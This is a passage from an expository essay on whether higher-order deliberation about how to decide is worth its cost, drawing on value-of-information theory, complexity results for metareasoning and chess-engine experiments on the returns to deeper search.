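The argument holds as long as the cost of each level never falls below some fixed amount, however small, even if the cost doesn't rise from one level to the next. With a minimum of one cent, the ceiling is 5,000 levels. There may be no ceiling if the costs shrink towards zero, as the time spent on each level does in Mongin's reply about finite time, but this is hard to imagine for a person, who needs at least a moment to think about anything.

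Thorstad's rapidly rising cost would reduce the maximum number of worthwhile levels. Suppose the first level costs $3 and each later level costs twice as much as the last. Four levels then cost $45 and five cost $93, so at most four can be worthwhile. The difference is much greater with a $100,000 prize, where a constant cost of $3 per level would allow up to 16,666 levels and a doubling cost only 14. So the worthwhile levels eventually run out even if costs stay constant, but showing that they run out soon when the stakes are high may require assuming that costs rise rapidly.

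The ceiling also limits how many levels the agent puts effort into, not how high those levels are. One of Lipman's procedures needs only two computations, but the second may concern uncertainty from any finite level. An agent who could jump straight to level 50 would use only one of the sixteen levels she is allowed. To rule this out, one would have to show that thinking at level 50 requires some thinking at most of the levels below it, or that it takes a great deal of effort by itself.

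In practice the limit is often much lower than 16. If the agent already draws one sample by habit and can't improve the samples themselves, the best stopping rule would raise her payoff from $67 to $74.14. She could therefore gain at most $7.14 from all the higher levels together, enough to pay for at most two of them at $3 each. She could gain more if she found a new source of evidence, such as the book of algorithms in Lipman's example.

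### When the first steps are worth nothing

In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz published a well-known result that seems to contradict steadily diminishing returns. As Chade and Schlee (2000) summarise it in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, the first tiny amount of information has a marginal value of zero under conditions that look quite general. Free information can't make an agent worse off, because she can ignore it. So unless the information is useless, its value must start at zero, stay nearly flat and then rise, so returns increase over some range.

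A small change to the sampling example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent initially thinks the first answer is 80% likely to be right, and samples cost only $1. If she draws one sample and it points to the second answer, she still thinks the first answer is 63% likely to be right and sticks with it. A single sample can't change her choice, so it is worth nothing. But if she draws two samples and both point to the second answer, the probability that the first is right falls to 42% and she switches.

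She could therefore draw one sample, and a second only if the first disagrees with her. This plan raises her expected payoff by $2.60 and costs $1.38 on average, for a net gain of $1.22. An agent who looks only one step ahead would miss this gain because she would never draw the first sample.

How common such cases are depends on the details of the model. Chade and Schlee note that Radner and Stiglitz gave examples with decreasing returns, which break the assumptions of their theorem. For instance, when the agent is evenly divided between two answers, even a slightly reliable sample has value because it is enough to tip her choice. The original theorem also assumed finitely many states of the world and possible signals. In *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002), Chade and Schlee point out that these assumptions exclude most models of how much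 information to collect, and they give more general conditions for the same result.

*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value, whatever the agent's payoffs. The condition depends only on how the information relates to the world. If it fails, the first small amount is valuable for some payoffs.

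The answer also depends on how one measures the amount of information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, shows that one natural measure gives diminishing returns throughout, while another, deliberately unfavourable one almost never does. For an agent whose thinking uses up time or other resources, the sensible measure is how much it uses. Thorstad measures in levels, which have no fixed size. D2 might contain one useful idea for one agent and hundreds for another, so the gain per level could rise even if the gain per hour of thought always fell.

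Some computations are useless until they are complete. In Savage's bet on a digit of π, the prize is €10 and the expected winnings from guessing are €1. If computing the digit takes ten steps at 50 cents each, and the first nine give the agent no information about the digit, each of those nine is a 50-cent loss when she considers it separately. All ten together cost €5 and raise her expected winnings by €9. She will see this only if she evaluates the whole computation before she starts, and she may then need to consider several computations of different lengths.

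Increasing returns can make an agent stop thinking before she reaches the worthwhile steps. But they don't raise the maximum number of levels, which depends only on the total she could gain by thinking, not on the order of the gains.

### Decisions that come up again

The ceiling rises when an agent can use the same result many times. Suppose a study to work out the best number of samples costs $60. If the result gains her $2.40 per decision, the study is not worthwhile for a single decision but breaks even after 25. If the study instead leads her to the rule of waiting for a two-sample lead, it gains her $7.14 per decision and pays for itself by the ninth.

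Over 100 decisions, perfect information would be worth $5,000 more than guessing. If thinking about method costs $3 a level and the agent only has to do it once, the maximum number of levels that could be worth their cost rises from 16 to 1,666. If the cost doubles at each level, the maximum rises from four to ten. Repetition therefore weakens the case against higher-order deliberation considerably, unless costs increase rapidly.

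The gain depends on whether later decisions resemble the first. In a 1996 review of the literature on bounded rationality, the economist John Conlisk listed conditions that help people learn to make good choices, including frequent practice, clear feedback and unchanging circumstances. He pointed out that a young person making a lifetime financial plan has almost none of these. Thorstad's saver is in a similar position. She chooses an amount every year, so a good method would help her for decades, but she may not learn whether hers was good until she retires.

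### Conlisk's first two problems

Conlisk had already built a model of the cost of optimising in 1988, at a time when very few economists included such a cost at all. In the version he described in 1996, the agent starts from a free rule of thumb, and her choice moves towards the best one, with some random error, as she puts more effort into deliberation. If T is the amount of effort, X(T) the choice it leads to, Π the payoff and C the cost of one unit of effort, she should choose T to maximise

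E[Π(X(T))] − CT

A decision-maker thinks until she finds the best choice when thinking is effortless, and uses a rule of thumb when it is very hard. In between, her choice mixes habit, reasoning and error.

Conlisk calls the original choice P and the problem of how much effort to put into it F(P). How much effort to put into F(P) is a further problem, F²(P), and the regress continues from there. He recommends that economists study P and F(P) and ignore the rest, at least to begin with, because the later problems seem to him "overly convoluted". This is close to Thorstad's view, but it is advice about what to put in a model, and Conlisk gives no calculation to support it.

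The regress objection to optimal procedures also applies to F(P). Conlisk considered whether an agent might still find the best amount of effort by trial and error over a long series of similar problems. This requires that the problems stay difficult enough for effort to matter, that the best amount of effort be the same for all of them, and that the agent settle on that amount. Conlisk thought these conditions were delicate, and suggested that a modeller might have to defend the assumption of optimal effort as only a compromise.

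He did add, crediting the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen, that payoffs are often flat near the best choice, so an agent can act quite differently from a perfectly rational one and lose very little. This supports the argument from flat curves. If T's payoffs are also flat near the best choice, she needs only a decent solution to F(P), and F²(P) would rarely be worth her time.

### Whether people stop for these reasons

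In the models so far, the agent stops thinking, or tries to, when the cost exceeds the benefit. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2022) look for the conditions under which a person behaves as if she compared a cost with a value at each step of reasoning. They don't assume that she calculates anything.

A companion paper with the same title, by Alaoui and Penta (2021), sets out the formal conditions. Four of them do most of the work of making cost and value comparable:

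- **Scope.** If every option pays the same, she doesn't want to think further for its own sake. Adding the same amount to the payoff of every option doesn't change whether she wants to continue.
- **Cost-independence.** Suppose every option pays $10 and she would need $3 to think for another minute. She would also need exactly $3 if every option paid $1,000.
- **Continuity.** If some payment would persuade her to take the next step, there is a payment that makes her exactly indifferent. That payment measures the cost of the step.
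- **Reasoning consistency.** She continues when she would rather choose with the understanding she expects to have after the next step than with the understanding she has now.

Further conditions determine how she values a step. Under some of them, she values it as information in the standard sense, so after each step she makes the best choice according to her beliefs at that point. The 2021 paper extends this to an agent who looks two steps ahead and expects to stop after the first step in some cases and continue in others. The agent with the 80% leaning needs this foresight to discover that her first sample is worth drawing. Looking ahead makes no difference if the second step's cost is too high for it ever to be worthwhile, and if that cost is zero, she treats both steps as one.

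Penta and Alaoui (2018) call the conditions for a cost-benefit description weak and intuitive, and conclude that such a description is justified for a large class of problems. But a person can meet these conditions and still think for much too long. In the paper's "maximum gain" version, the agent judges a step by the most it could gain her. In the sampling example, a sample could always turn a wrong answer into a right one, which is worth $100, so this agent would keep paying $3 a sample indefinitely. She is comparing a cost with a benefit, but she uses the maximum benefit instead of the expected benefit in Russell and Wefald's formula.

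Penta and Alaoui mention two patterns of behaviour that don't seem to fit the cost-benefit description. One is choking under pressure, when people perform worse because more is at stake. This seems to violate cost-independence. If a $100,000 prize makes it harder for someone to think clearly, raising the stakes increases the cost of each step as well as its benefit, and she may think less about her most important decisions. The ceiling on levels would then rise more slowly with the stakes than the formula suggests, or even fall.

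The other is aversion to thinking, or to overthinking. In *The Price of Flexibility*, Ortoleva (2008) models an agent who dislikes large sets of options because choosing from them requires thinking. If she could stop thinking whenever she liked, she would have little reason to mind a longer menu, since she could pick something from the part she had already read. She has a reason to avoid it if she knows she will feel compelled to compare everything. By the time she calculates that higher levels are not worth the effort, it may be too late, because she needs to avoid being drawn into them in the first place. Asking someone else for a short list might help her more than a better stopping rule.

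## Complexity results on how fast the cost grows

How many levels an agent could find worthwhile depends heavily on what each level costs, and the examples so far used invented costs. Complexity theory might provide better figures. This branch of computer science studies how the time and memory a problem requires grow with the problem's size. Lipman left the size of deliberation costs to this field.

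### Counting options

The number of options is a poor predictor of how much computation it takes to choose among them. Suppose D0 contains two actions, and each higher level adds one new computation that has two possible results and that the agent can run before doing anything from the level below. In the prime-number example, D1 could add the primality test, and D2 could add a way to find out how much computation the test would take.

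At D1 she can take either action at once, or run the test and choose an action for each of its two results. There are four ways to assign actions to results (two of them ignore the result), so D1 has six options. At D2 she can take any of those six at once, or run the new computation and choose one of the six for each of its two results, so D2 has 6 + 36 = 42 options. In general, if one level has N options, the next has N + N².

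| Level | Options | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|
| D0 | 2 | 2 |
| D1 | 6 | 6 |
| D2 | 42 | 18 |
| D3 | 1,806 | 54 |
| D4 | 3,263,442 | 162 |

If she examined every option and spent a second on each, D3 would take her half an hour and D4 nearly 38 days. D5, with more than ten trillion options, would take over 300,000 years.

She can solve the problem much faster by working backwards. What she does after one result doesn't affect how well she does after the other, so she can find the best response to each separately. To solve D2, she solves D1 three times, once with her present beliefs and once with the beliefs she would have after each of the new computation's two possible results. Solving D1 each time means solving D0 three times, and solving D0 takes two evaluations, one per action. D4 therefore takes 162 evaluations, or less than three minutes.

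The number of evaluations still triples with every level, because she can skip each computation or get one of two results from it, and she has to consider every combination. D10 would take 118,098 evaluations, or about 33 hours, and D20 would take nearly seven billion, or about 220 years.

Even the tripling assumes that she can run all the computations. If she has time for only two, which can be any two, there are 1 + 2i² combinations to consider at level i instead of 3ⁱ. D20 then takes 1,602 evaluations, or about 27 minutes, and the time grows roughly with the square of the level.

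### What "NP-hard" and "PSPACE-hard" mean

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size n, such as n³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ. With an input of size 60 and a thousand steps a second, n³ steps take less than four minutes and 2ⁿ steps take about 37 million years.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, can a hiker pack items worth at least $1,000 into a knapsack that holds 10 kilograms? Finding a suitable set of items may take a long time, but checking one only requires adding up the weights and values. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time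 algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, though this is unproved.

To show that a problem is NP-hard, researchers translate a known NP-hard problem into it. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a parent who discovers an easy way to turn her scheduling problems into map-colouring puzzles. Her child colours the map so that no two neighbouring areas match, and she reads her schedule off the result. If colouring were always easy, scheduling would be too. Since scheduling is NP-hard, colouring must be as well.

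PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A program could search the 81 combinations at D4 with little memory, because it can examine them one at a time without storing them all. PSPACE includes everything in NP, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Solving such a problem often means finding a plan against an opponent or against chance. The plan has to cover everything that could happen, so it may be too long even to check. Theorists suspect that these problems are harder than anything in NP.

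Both terms describe worst cases. If P ≠ NP, as is generally believed, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but one might still solve nearly all the cases that arise in practice. They also describe what happens as the input grows, for instance when there are more computations to choose from. Thorstad's claim is about what happens as the level rises, and a problem can become very hard as its input grows while staying at D1.

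### Choosing what to think about

The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm studied three D1 problems in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003). In each, an agent must decide how best to use a limited amount of deliberation.

One problem is how a newspaper company should divide the five hours from midnight to 5 a.m. between improving its delivery routes in three cities. The company knows exactly how much it would save by working on each city's routes for any length of time. In one example, it does best to spend three hours on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, it should instead spend all of them on the third city and save 4. In general, deciding whether a given number of steps can produce a given total saving is NP-complete, even without any uncertainty.

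In the proof, work on city i saves nothing during the first cᵢ steps, which are setup, and then saves one unit per step until the saving reaches vᵢ. If the company has C + V steps and must save V units, it needs V productive steps, which leaves at most C for setup. So it must find cities whose setup times add up to at most C and whose possible savings add up to at least V, which is the knapsack problem.

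This problem is often manageable in practice. Conitzer and Sandholm note that they prove only "weak" NP-completeness, meaning that the difficulty depends on very large numbers. For 100 cities and 300 minutes, a computer could solve the problem in moments by building a table of the best saving for each number of minutes, which would take about 4.5 million comparisons.

The problem can also be solved in polynomial time if returns diminish throughout for every city, since the company can then give each successive minute to the city where it would help most. This creates a tension between the two halves of Thorstad's claim, because if the benefits of thinking diminish steadily, deciding what to think about takes little computation. Conitzer and Sandholm accept that returns tend to diminish, but say they usually don't do so throughout. Many algorithms achieve nothing while they are setting up,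 and a program that has run out of small improvements to a route may start gaining again when it tries larger ones.

In another problem, a robot can dig at one of three sites, one for gold, one for silver and one for copper. Gold is worth 5 and is present with probability 1/8. Silver is worth 3 and copper 2, and each is present with probability 1/2. Digging and finding nothing is worth 0, and not digging is worth 1. The robot has five units of time. Testing for silver takes three, and testing for gold or copper takes two. The best plan is to test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver and for copper if there isn't. This plan is worth about 2.28, compared with 1.5 for digging at the silver site without any tests. If the robot starts with a different test and chooses optimally afterward, it gets 2.25 or 2.23.

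With many more sites, finding the best plan is NP-hard, even if each evaluation takes a single step with two possible results and every action turns out to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The difficulty comes from fitting evaluations into the available time. Suppose the agent has ten hours and three possible tests. One takes six hours and has a 0.8% chance of revealing an excellent action, and the other two take five hours each and have a 0.6% chance each. The six-hour test offers the best chance per hour but leaves too little time for either of the others, so the agent should run both five-hour tests, for a combined chance of nearly 1.2%. This is another knapsack problem, and with 100 tests there are more than 10³⁰ possible sets.

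D0 is easy in this problem because an agent who does no further thinking only has to pick the highest from a list of expected values. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore prove a jump in worst-case difficulty between D0 and D1.

Their most significant result, in their view, concerns a robot that must identify what is in front of it. In their example, the robot has come to a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping over a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. A wrong guess destroys the robot, so it needs to be certain. If it has time for one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, where the gap could only be a staircase. If it has time for two, it should first drop something and listen for it to land, then choose the second test based on what it hears. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting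 with any other test gives at most 1/3.

Choosing tests like these is PSPACE-hard in general. The agent repeatedly picks a test and gets a random answer from those that fit the facts. Conitzer and Sandholm prove this by translating a game into this form. In the game, a player's moves alternate with random ones in setting the variables in a logical formula, and the player needs at least an even chance of making the formula true. The problem is still NP-hard if the facts allow only one answer to each test.

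Conitzer and Sandholm do not regard these results as an argument against metareasoning. They give their agents a fixed limit on deliberation and leave open how hard the problems are when each step has a cost instead, as in Russell and Wefald's formula. They also leave "meta-metareasoning" to future research, so they prove nothing about D2.

### Deciding when to stop planning

Some D1 problems are easier. Lin, Kolobov and colleagues proved in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) that deciding optimally when to plan is at most polynomially harder than the planning itself.

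Their agent acts in a Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of states in which each action has a cost and leads to other states with known probabilities. The agent wants to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. It can think only while it idles, and idling also has consequences. For example, a Mars rover that keeps planning as a sandstorm approaches may be damaged.

Lin and colleagues define the metareasoning problem as a larger decision process in which each state pairs a state of the world with a state of the planner. The planner is a fixed program that runs one instruction per idle step, and the agent can interrupt it at any time to read off a recommended action. In each state, the agent either idles, which lets the planner continue, or takes the action the planner currently recommends. A solution is a rule for choosing between idling and acting that reaches the goal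 at the lowest expected total cost.

To prove the theorem, one runs the planner to the end, records every state it passes through, pairs each one with every state of the world, and solves the resulting process by a standard polynomial-time method. With 10,000 states of the world and a million planner steps, there are ten billion pairs, which is a lot of work, but the work grows polynomially with the number of pairs.

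This is consistent with the hardness results, because the agent here has one planner and decides only whether to keep running it, whereas the digging robot had to choose among many tests. The theorem also measures metareasoning time relative to the planner's running time, so if planning takes exponential time, metareasoning may too.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". Recording the planner's states may require the agent to finish planning before it can decide whether to plan. The construction also assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner will behave. Metareasoning itself takes time, so the agent has to divide its time between metareasoning and planning. Lin and colleagues say this leads to an endless series of "ever-costlier" problems, though they don't prove that the costs keep rising.

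They do prove that the metareasoning problem is a decision process of the same kind as the original, so one can apply the theorem to it again. (Formally, an idle step would then advance the planner and the metareasoning together.) If each level squared the number of steps, a problem that takes 10 steps would lead to problems that take 100, 10,000 and 100 million. But "at most polynomially harder" is only an upper bound, so the theorem also allows each level to add only ten steps, which would give 10, 20, 30 and 40.

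Taken literally, the bound implies that if the original planning takes polynomial time, so does any fixed number of levels above it, because a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial. For example, squaring n steps three times gives n⁸ steps. Complexity theorists would count that as tractable, though an agent with n = 100 would need 10¹⁶ steps.

Because the exact solution was impractical, Lin and colleagues devised an approximation that estimates the value of one more round of planning as if the agent would never plan again after that. The planner keeps an upper limit on the expected cost of each action, and the approximation assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the next round will lower this limit by no more than the last one did. The extra calculation in each state the agent visits grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

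They tested the approximation on four versions of a 100-by-100 windy grid, averaging 1,000 runs per condition. In the simplest version, the agent's initial route had more than ten times the cost of the best one. The approximation beat agents that planned for a fixed number of rounds at the start or at random moments, even when those agents had optimal settings. It also did well where thinking at the starting point had an especially high cost, because it moved on before doing most of its planning.

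The approximation gained little on a grid where the agent drifted in the wind while it thought, usually away from the goal. Planning for one to three rounds at the start was nearly optimal on this grid. An agent using the approximation sometimes drifted into unfamiliar squares, where it had to think again and so drifted further. When a helpful wind along one edge made such mistakes easier to recover from, the approximation did much better.

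Lin and colleagues also tried estimating the value of several rounds of planning at a time, which should have corrected the approximation's short-sightedness, but it performed poorly because errors in the estimates accumulated. This added depth within D1 rather than a new level, but a similar problem could arise at higher levels if each relies on rough estimates from the level below.

### Finding good heuristics

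Heuristics take little effort to use, which is part of Thorstad's case that they can be rational. But an agent also needs a heuristic that suits her circumstances. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues propose that people have an "adaptive toolbox", a collection of simple rules that evolution, culture and learning have fitted to their environment. *Demons of Ecological Rationality* (Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2018) argues that this theory only moves the intractable computation from using the rules to acquiring them.

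Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, restate their theorem and extend it. In their model, an environment is a list of situations, each specifying which events occur and which actions would be good enough. A heuristic is an ordered list of cues with an action for each, such as "if she smiles, trust her", and a default action if no cue applies. A toolbox contains one or more heuristics and a selector, built in the same way, that decides which to use. A toolbox's score is the share of situations in which it leads to a good enough action. Finding a toolbox of limited size that reaches a given minimum score is NP-hard for any minimum above zero.

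With ten possible actions and ten events, there are about 4 × 10⁴⁵ toolboxes, and with a hundred events there are about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸. Rich and colleagues point out that these numbers alone don't prove the problem is hard, just as the three million options at D4 didn't. Their proof translates a known NP-hard problem, finding a small group of members in a network who between them are linked to everyone else, into the problem of choosing a toolbox.

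The task stays NP-hard with only two actions, and even when a good toolbox is guaranteed to exist. Updating a good toolbox after a single small change in the environment is also NP-hard. Such a change may require rebuilding much of the toolbox, so a process that makes one small improvement at a time can get stuck.

A heuristic is a procedure for acting, so finding one is a D1 problem. D2 adds a selector, which is a way of choosing a procedure. Rich and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard even when the toolbox contains a single heuristic, leaving nothing to select. So the theorem is further evidence that D1 can be hard, but not that D2 is harder.

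In their 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues compare two other kinds of mind. The first makes the best possible trade-off between the quality of its decisions and the effort they take, but finding a design for it is intractable. The second maximises expected utility regardless of effort. It is easy to design, because a short program is enough to evaluate every option and pick the best, but that program takes hopelessly long to run. Making a method easier to choose can therefore make it harder to use, and vice versa.

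How much this matters to a person depends on whether she has to find good heuristics by thinking. If evolution or her culture supplied them, she didn't have to deliberate to find them.

Another suggestion is that evolution works out the best way of behaving in advance, so that people don't have to. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that working this out "may itself also be intractable", but they offer no proof. Their main point is that the behaviour can be intractable to carry out even if evolution has found it. Evolution could avoid this by storing the right answer for every situation, but people can understand and reason about endlessly many new situations.

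### Approximation, restricted inputs and typical cases

All these results still allow an agent to settle for a rough answer. In the ten-hour testing problem, she could add tests from the highest chance per hour down until one doesn't fit, compare the result with the best single test, and take the better of the two. By a standard result about knapsack problems, this rule always achieves at least half of the best possible total. Here it gives her 0.8 of a possible 1.2 percentage points. The digging robot lost even less by starting with the wrong test.

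Approximation is not always easier, however. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of calculating probabilities in a large network of connected events, which is NP-hard both exactly and approximately. They distinguish answers that resemble the best one, answers that are nearly as good as the best one, and answers that are likely to be the best. An agent whose thinking takes time and effort mostly wants an answer that is nearly as good, but for many NP-hard problems no polynomial-time method can guarantee even that unless every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time. The toolbox theorem already covers rough answers, since it holds even if the agent would settle for a good enough action in only one situation out of a hundred.

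Van Rooij and colleagues are more hopeful about restricting the inputs, because an NP-hard problem may be easy when some feature of it stays small. Suppose a decision takes 2ᵏ × n steps, where k is the number of cues that matter and n is the number of past cases to consult. With 1,000 cases, five cues require 32,000 steps, but fifty require more than 10¹⁸. Anyone who relies on this reply has to say which feature stays small and give some reason to believe it does.

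Rich and colleagues (2019) make a similar demand of people who object that the worst cases may never arise. They accept that this is possible, but want defenders of the toolbox theory to identify the conditions that rule those cases out. They also reject luck as an explanation. A fair coin could land tails a hundred times in a row, but anyone who wants to explain that sequence should check whether the coin is fair.

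This is a reasonable demand on a theory of how minds evolved, but it has less force against an agent who is only trying to make a decision. If the saver knows five ways of choosing an amount to save, she can compare them without knowing why her problem is easy or whether other people's would be. Programs that learn from experience when to think can also avoid much of the calculation at decision time.

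### From D0 to D1, and further up

Conitzer and Sandholm's results support Thorstad's claim about rising cost for the step from D0 to D1 if an agent has many possible computations and insists on the best way to use them. Even then, the rise does not always occur, since the same step is only polynomial for Lin and colleagues' planner, and for the newspaper company if returns diminish throughout.

None of these papers proves that D2 is harder than D1. D2 contains all of D1's options, so a method that solves every version of D2 exactly must also solve the versions where the new options are worthless, which amount to D1. The worst-case computation needed for an exact solution therefore never falls as the levels rise, but this is a much weaker result than showing that it rises rapidly.

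Standard complexity classes may also be too coarse to show an increase in difficulty. Identifying what is in the gap is already PSPACE-hard at D1. If someone adds computations at D2 and D3 and lists them all with their possible results, a program can still examine one course of events at a time, so the enlarged problem stays in PSPACE as long as each course is reasonably short. D10 might take thousands of times as long as D1, as in the option-counting example, and still belong to the same class.

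D2 may take much less time than D1 for an agent who doesn't insist on an exact solution. Finding the best set from 100 possible tests could take her longer than she has. But she could compare two rules for choosing tests, such as "cheapest first" and "best chance per hour", by trying both on a few past cases. That comparison is deliberation at D2, and theorems about finding the best set don't set a minimum time for it.

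## Experiments with computer programs

Worst-case theorems do not establish how much an extra step of thinking is worth in an ordinary decision. An experimenter can measure this by having a computer program make thousands of decisions with different fixed amounts of thinking and comparing the results. Most such experiments concern depth within a level, and chess has the longest record of them.

### One move deeper

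A chess program tries out its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. At some depth it stops, scores each position it has reached with an evaluation function (a formula or neural network that estimates who is winning), and works backwards to the best first move. Programmers measure depth in plies (a ply is one move by one player) and playing strength in Elo points. If a draw counts as half a win, a player rated 100 points above her opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 200 points above, 76%.

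In 1982 Ken Thompson set his chess computer Belle to play copies of itself that searched one ply less. Between depths 3 and 8, each extra ply added an average of 246 rating points, and the gain showed no sign of shrinking with depth. Later experiments with other programs mostly gave similar results. But *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) argues that all of these experiments used too few games to detect a decline. Thompson's matches had 20 games each, and a player with an expected score of 70% can easily score anything from 50% to 90% in 20 games.

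Heinz calculated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. He then ran seven matches, 14,650 games in all, between copies of the commercial program Fritz 6 whose search depths differed by one ply. The table gives the results for the deeper copy.

| Depths | Won | Drawn | Score | Elo advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 71.5% | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 72.5% | 169 |
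| 8 v 7 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 68.8% | 137 |
| 9 v 8 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 66.4% | 118 |
| 10 v 9 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 65.6% | 112 |
| 11 v 10 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 64.1% | 101 |
| 12 v 11 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 61.9% | 84 |

The gain per ply fell by half between depth 7 and depth 12. Heinz could say with 95% confidence that the last three steps gained less than the first two, but not how fast the gain declined. His data also fit a pattern he thought very unlikely, with a constant gain up to depth 8 and a smaller constant gain after that. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels and found them higher than Heinz had thought.

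Part of the decline may be due to chess itself. The deeper copy lost about 11% of its games throughout, but draws increasingly replaced its wins. It can win only if its opponent makes a mistake, and an opponent searching eleven plies makes fewer serious mistakes than one searching five. If both players were hard to beat, there would be little room for better results, however useful the extra thinking was.

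Diminishing returns are much less visible in how often deeper search changes a program's preferred move. In 1997 Robert Hyatt and Monroe Newborn ran the program Crafty on 347 positions, to a depth of 14 plies. From depth 9 onwards, each extra ply changed Crafty's preferred move in about 15% to 17% of the positions, and this rate hardly fell. Heinz found a steady rate of about 15% with his own program, as far as depth 16. If Fritz behaves in the same way, its later changes of move are about as frequent as the earlier ones but win fewer games.

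Diogo Ferreira repeated the exercise in 2013 with Houdini, a much stronger program, at depths up to 20. He put the gain at about 66 points per ply, less than Heinz had found at any depth. But he got this figure by fitting a straight line, which assumes that the gain is constant. Guid and Bratko, who ran three programs on more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, found that the decline depends on who is winning, by how much, and how good the evaluation function is. The rate at which returns to depth diminish therefore varies, even within chess.

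### What the extra move costs

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, explain why looking further ahead takes so much computation. If each player always has ten possible moves, a program has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four plies ahead and a million to look six.

Good programs avoid most of this work by skipping moves that look hopeless. *Branching Factor of top engines*, a post on a programmers' forum, reports measurements of Houdini 3 on 30 positions. Each extra ply multiplied the number of positions the program examined by 1.86 on average. If Fritz's work had grown at the same rate, its twelfth ply would have taken about 22 times as much work as its seventh, for half the gain.

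The multiplier can also fall as the search gets deeper. According to *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish chess project, Stockfish 17 examined 3,634 positions to reach depth 10 from the start of a game, 631,058 to reach depth 20, and 6,276,969 to reach depth 30. The total grew by about 67% per ply between depths 10 and 20, but by only about 26% per ply between depths 20 and 30. The thirtieth ply still added more positions than the twentieth, about 734,000 compared with 151,000.

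The amount of search needed per ply also varies between programs. Stockfish 9 searched 208 million positions to reach depth 30, about 33 times as many as Stockfish 17, because the newer version skips far more moves. For an agent whose thinking uses up limited resources, the number of positions or the time spent is a better measure than depth.

Thompson and colleagues found that, across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, ten times as much computing power went with 242 more Elo points. If that relation holds, each further gain of 242 points requires ten times as much computing power as the one before. But the programs also improved in other ways over that period, and some of the 242 points may be due to those improvements.

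Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, avoided this difficulty by testing one program with different amounts of search. He trained a neural network for two and a half days on games against itself and had it play Stockfish 13. In this kind of program, a search is a single pass through a line of moves, usually ending in a new position for the network to evaluate.

| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over previous row | Gain per 100 extra searches |
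|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 0.15 |

Each rating comes from 100 games and could be wrong by about 50 points either way, so the last drop, from 189 to 137, may be due to chance. The earlier drop, from 469 to 189, is much too large to be explained that way. With the two largest budgets, the program ran several searches at once. This saves time but can make each search less useful, which may explain some of the decline.

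Stockfish also gained less from extra thinking time when it already had more. Eight times as much time added about 390 points when it started with ten seconds for the whole game (plus a little for each move), but only 218 when it started with a minute. *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* reports a separate test of more than 110,000 games, in which each doubling of the number of positions searched gained Stockfish less than the one before, until the gain was almost zero. Only a few hundred of those games used the largest number of positions.

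Extra thinking that helps when time is unlimited can hurt when time is limited. Stockfish has a setting that makes it work out the five best moves instead of only the best one. When two copies searched to the same fixed depth, the one with this setting gained 64 points. When both had the same amount of time for the game, it lost 235 points, because examining the other four moves used time it needed to look further ahead.

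An experiment that varies only search depth also cannot measure the value of a better evaluation function. Braun trained a small, fast network to imitate a larger one. The small network trailed by 176 points when each network had 25 searches per move and by 258 when each had 250, so the difference in accuracy mattered more with deeper search. Given the extra searches its speed allowed, 58 against the larger network's 25, the small network trailed by only 38 points. A program choosing between a slow, accurate network and a fast, rough one would be choosing a procedure, and the returns to depth under either network would be a poor guide to the value of that choice.

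### When deeper search makes worse choices

In all of these experiments, more thinking improved the program's play, at least if we ignore the computing time it took. But in the early 1980s the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, deeper search makes the choice of move worse, an effect he called pathology.

Suppose that every position in a game is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is, that each player always has two moves, and that wins and losses are scattered at random. In this invented example, 62% of positions are won for the player to move, since that proportion stays the same from one ply to the next, and a program misjudges 10% of the positions at which it stops searching. Errors become more common as the program works backwards. A position is won if at least one of its two moves leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, so when both moves are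 actually bad, misjudging either one makes the position look won. The program misjudges 11.7% of positions after working back one ply, 14.1% after two, and 16% after three.

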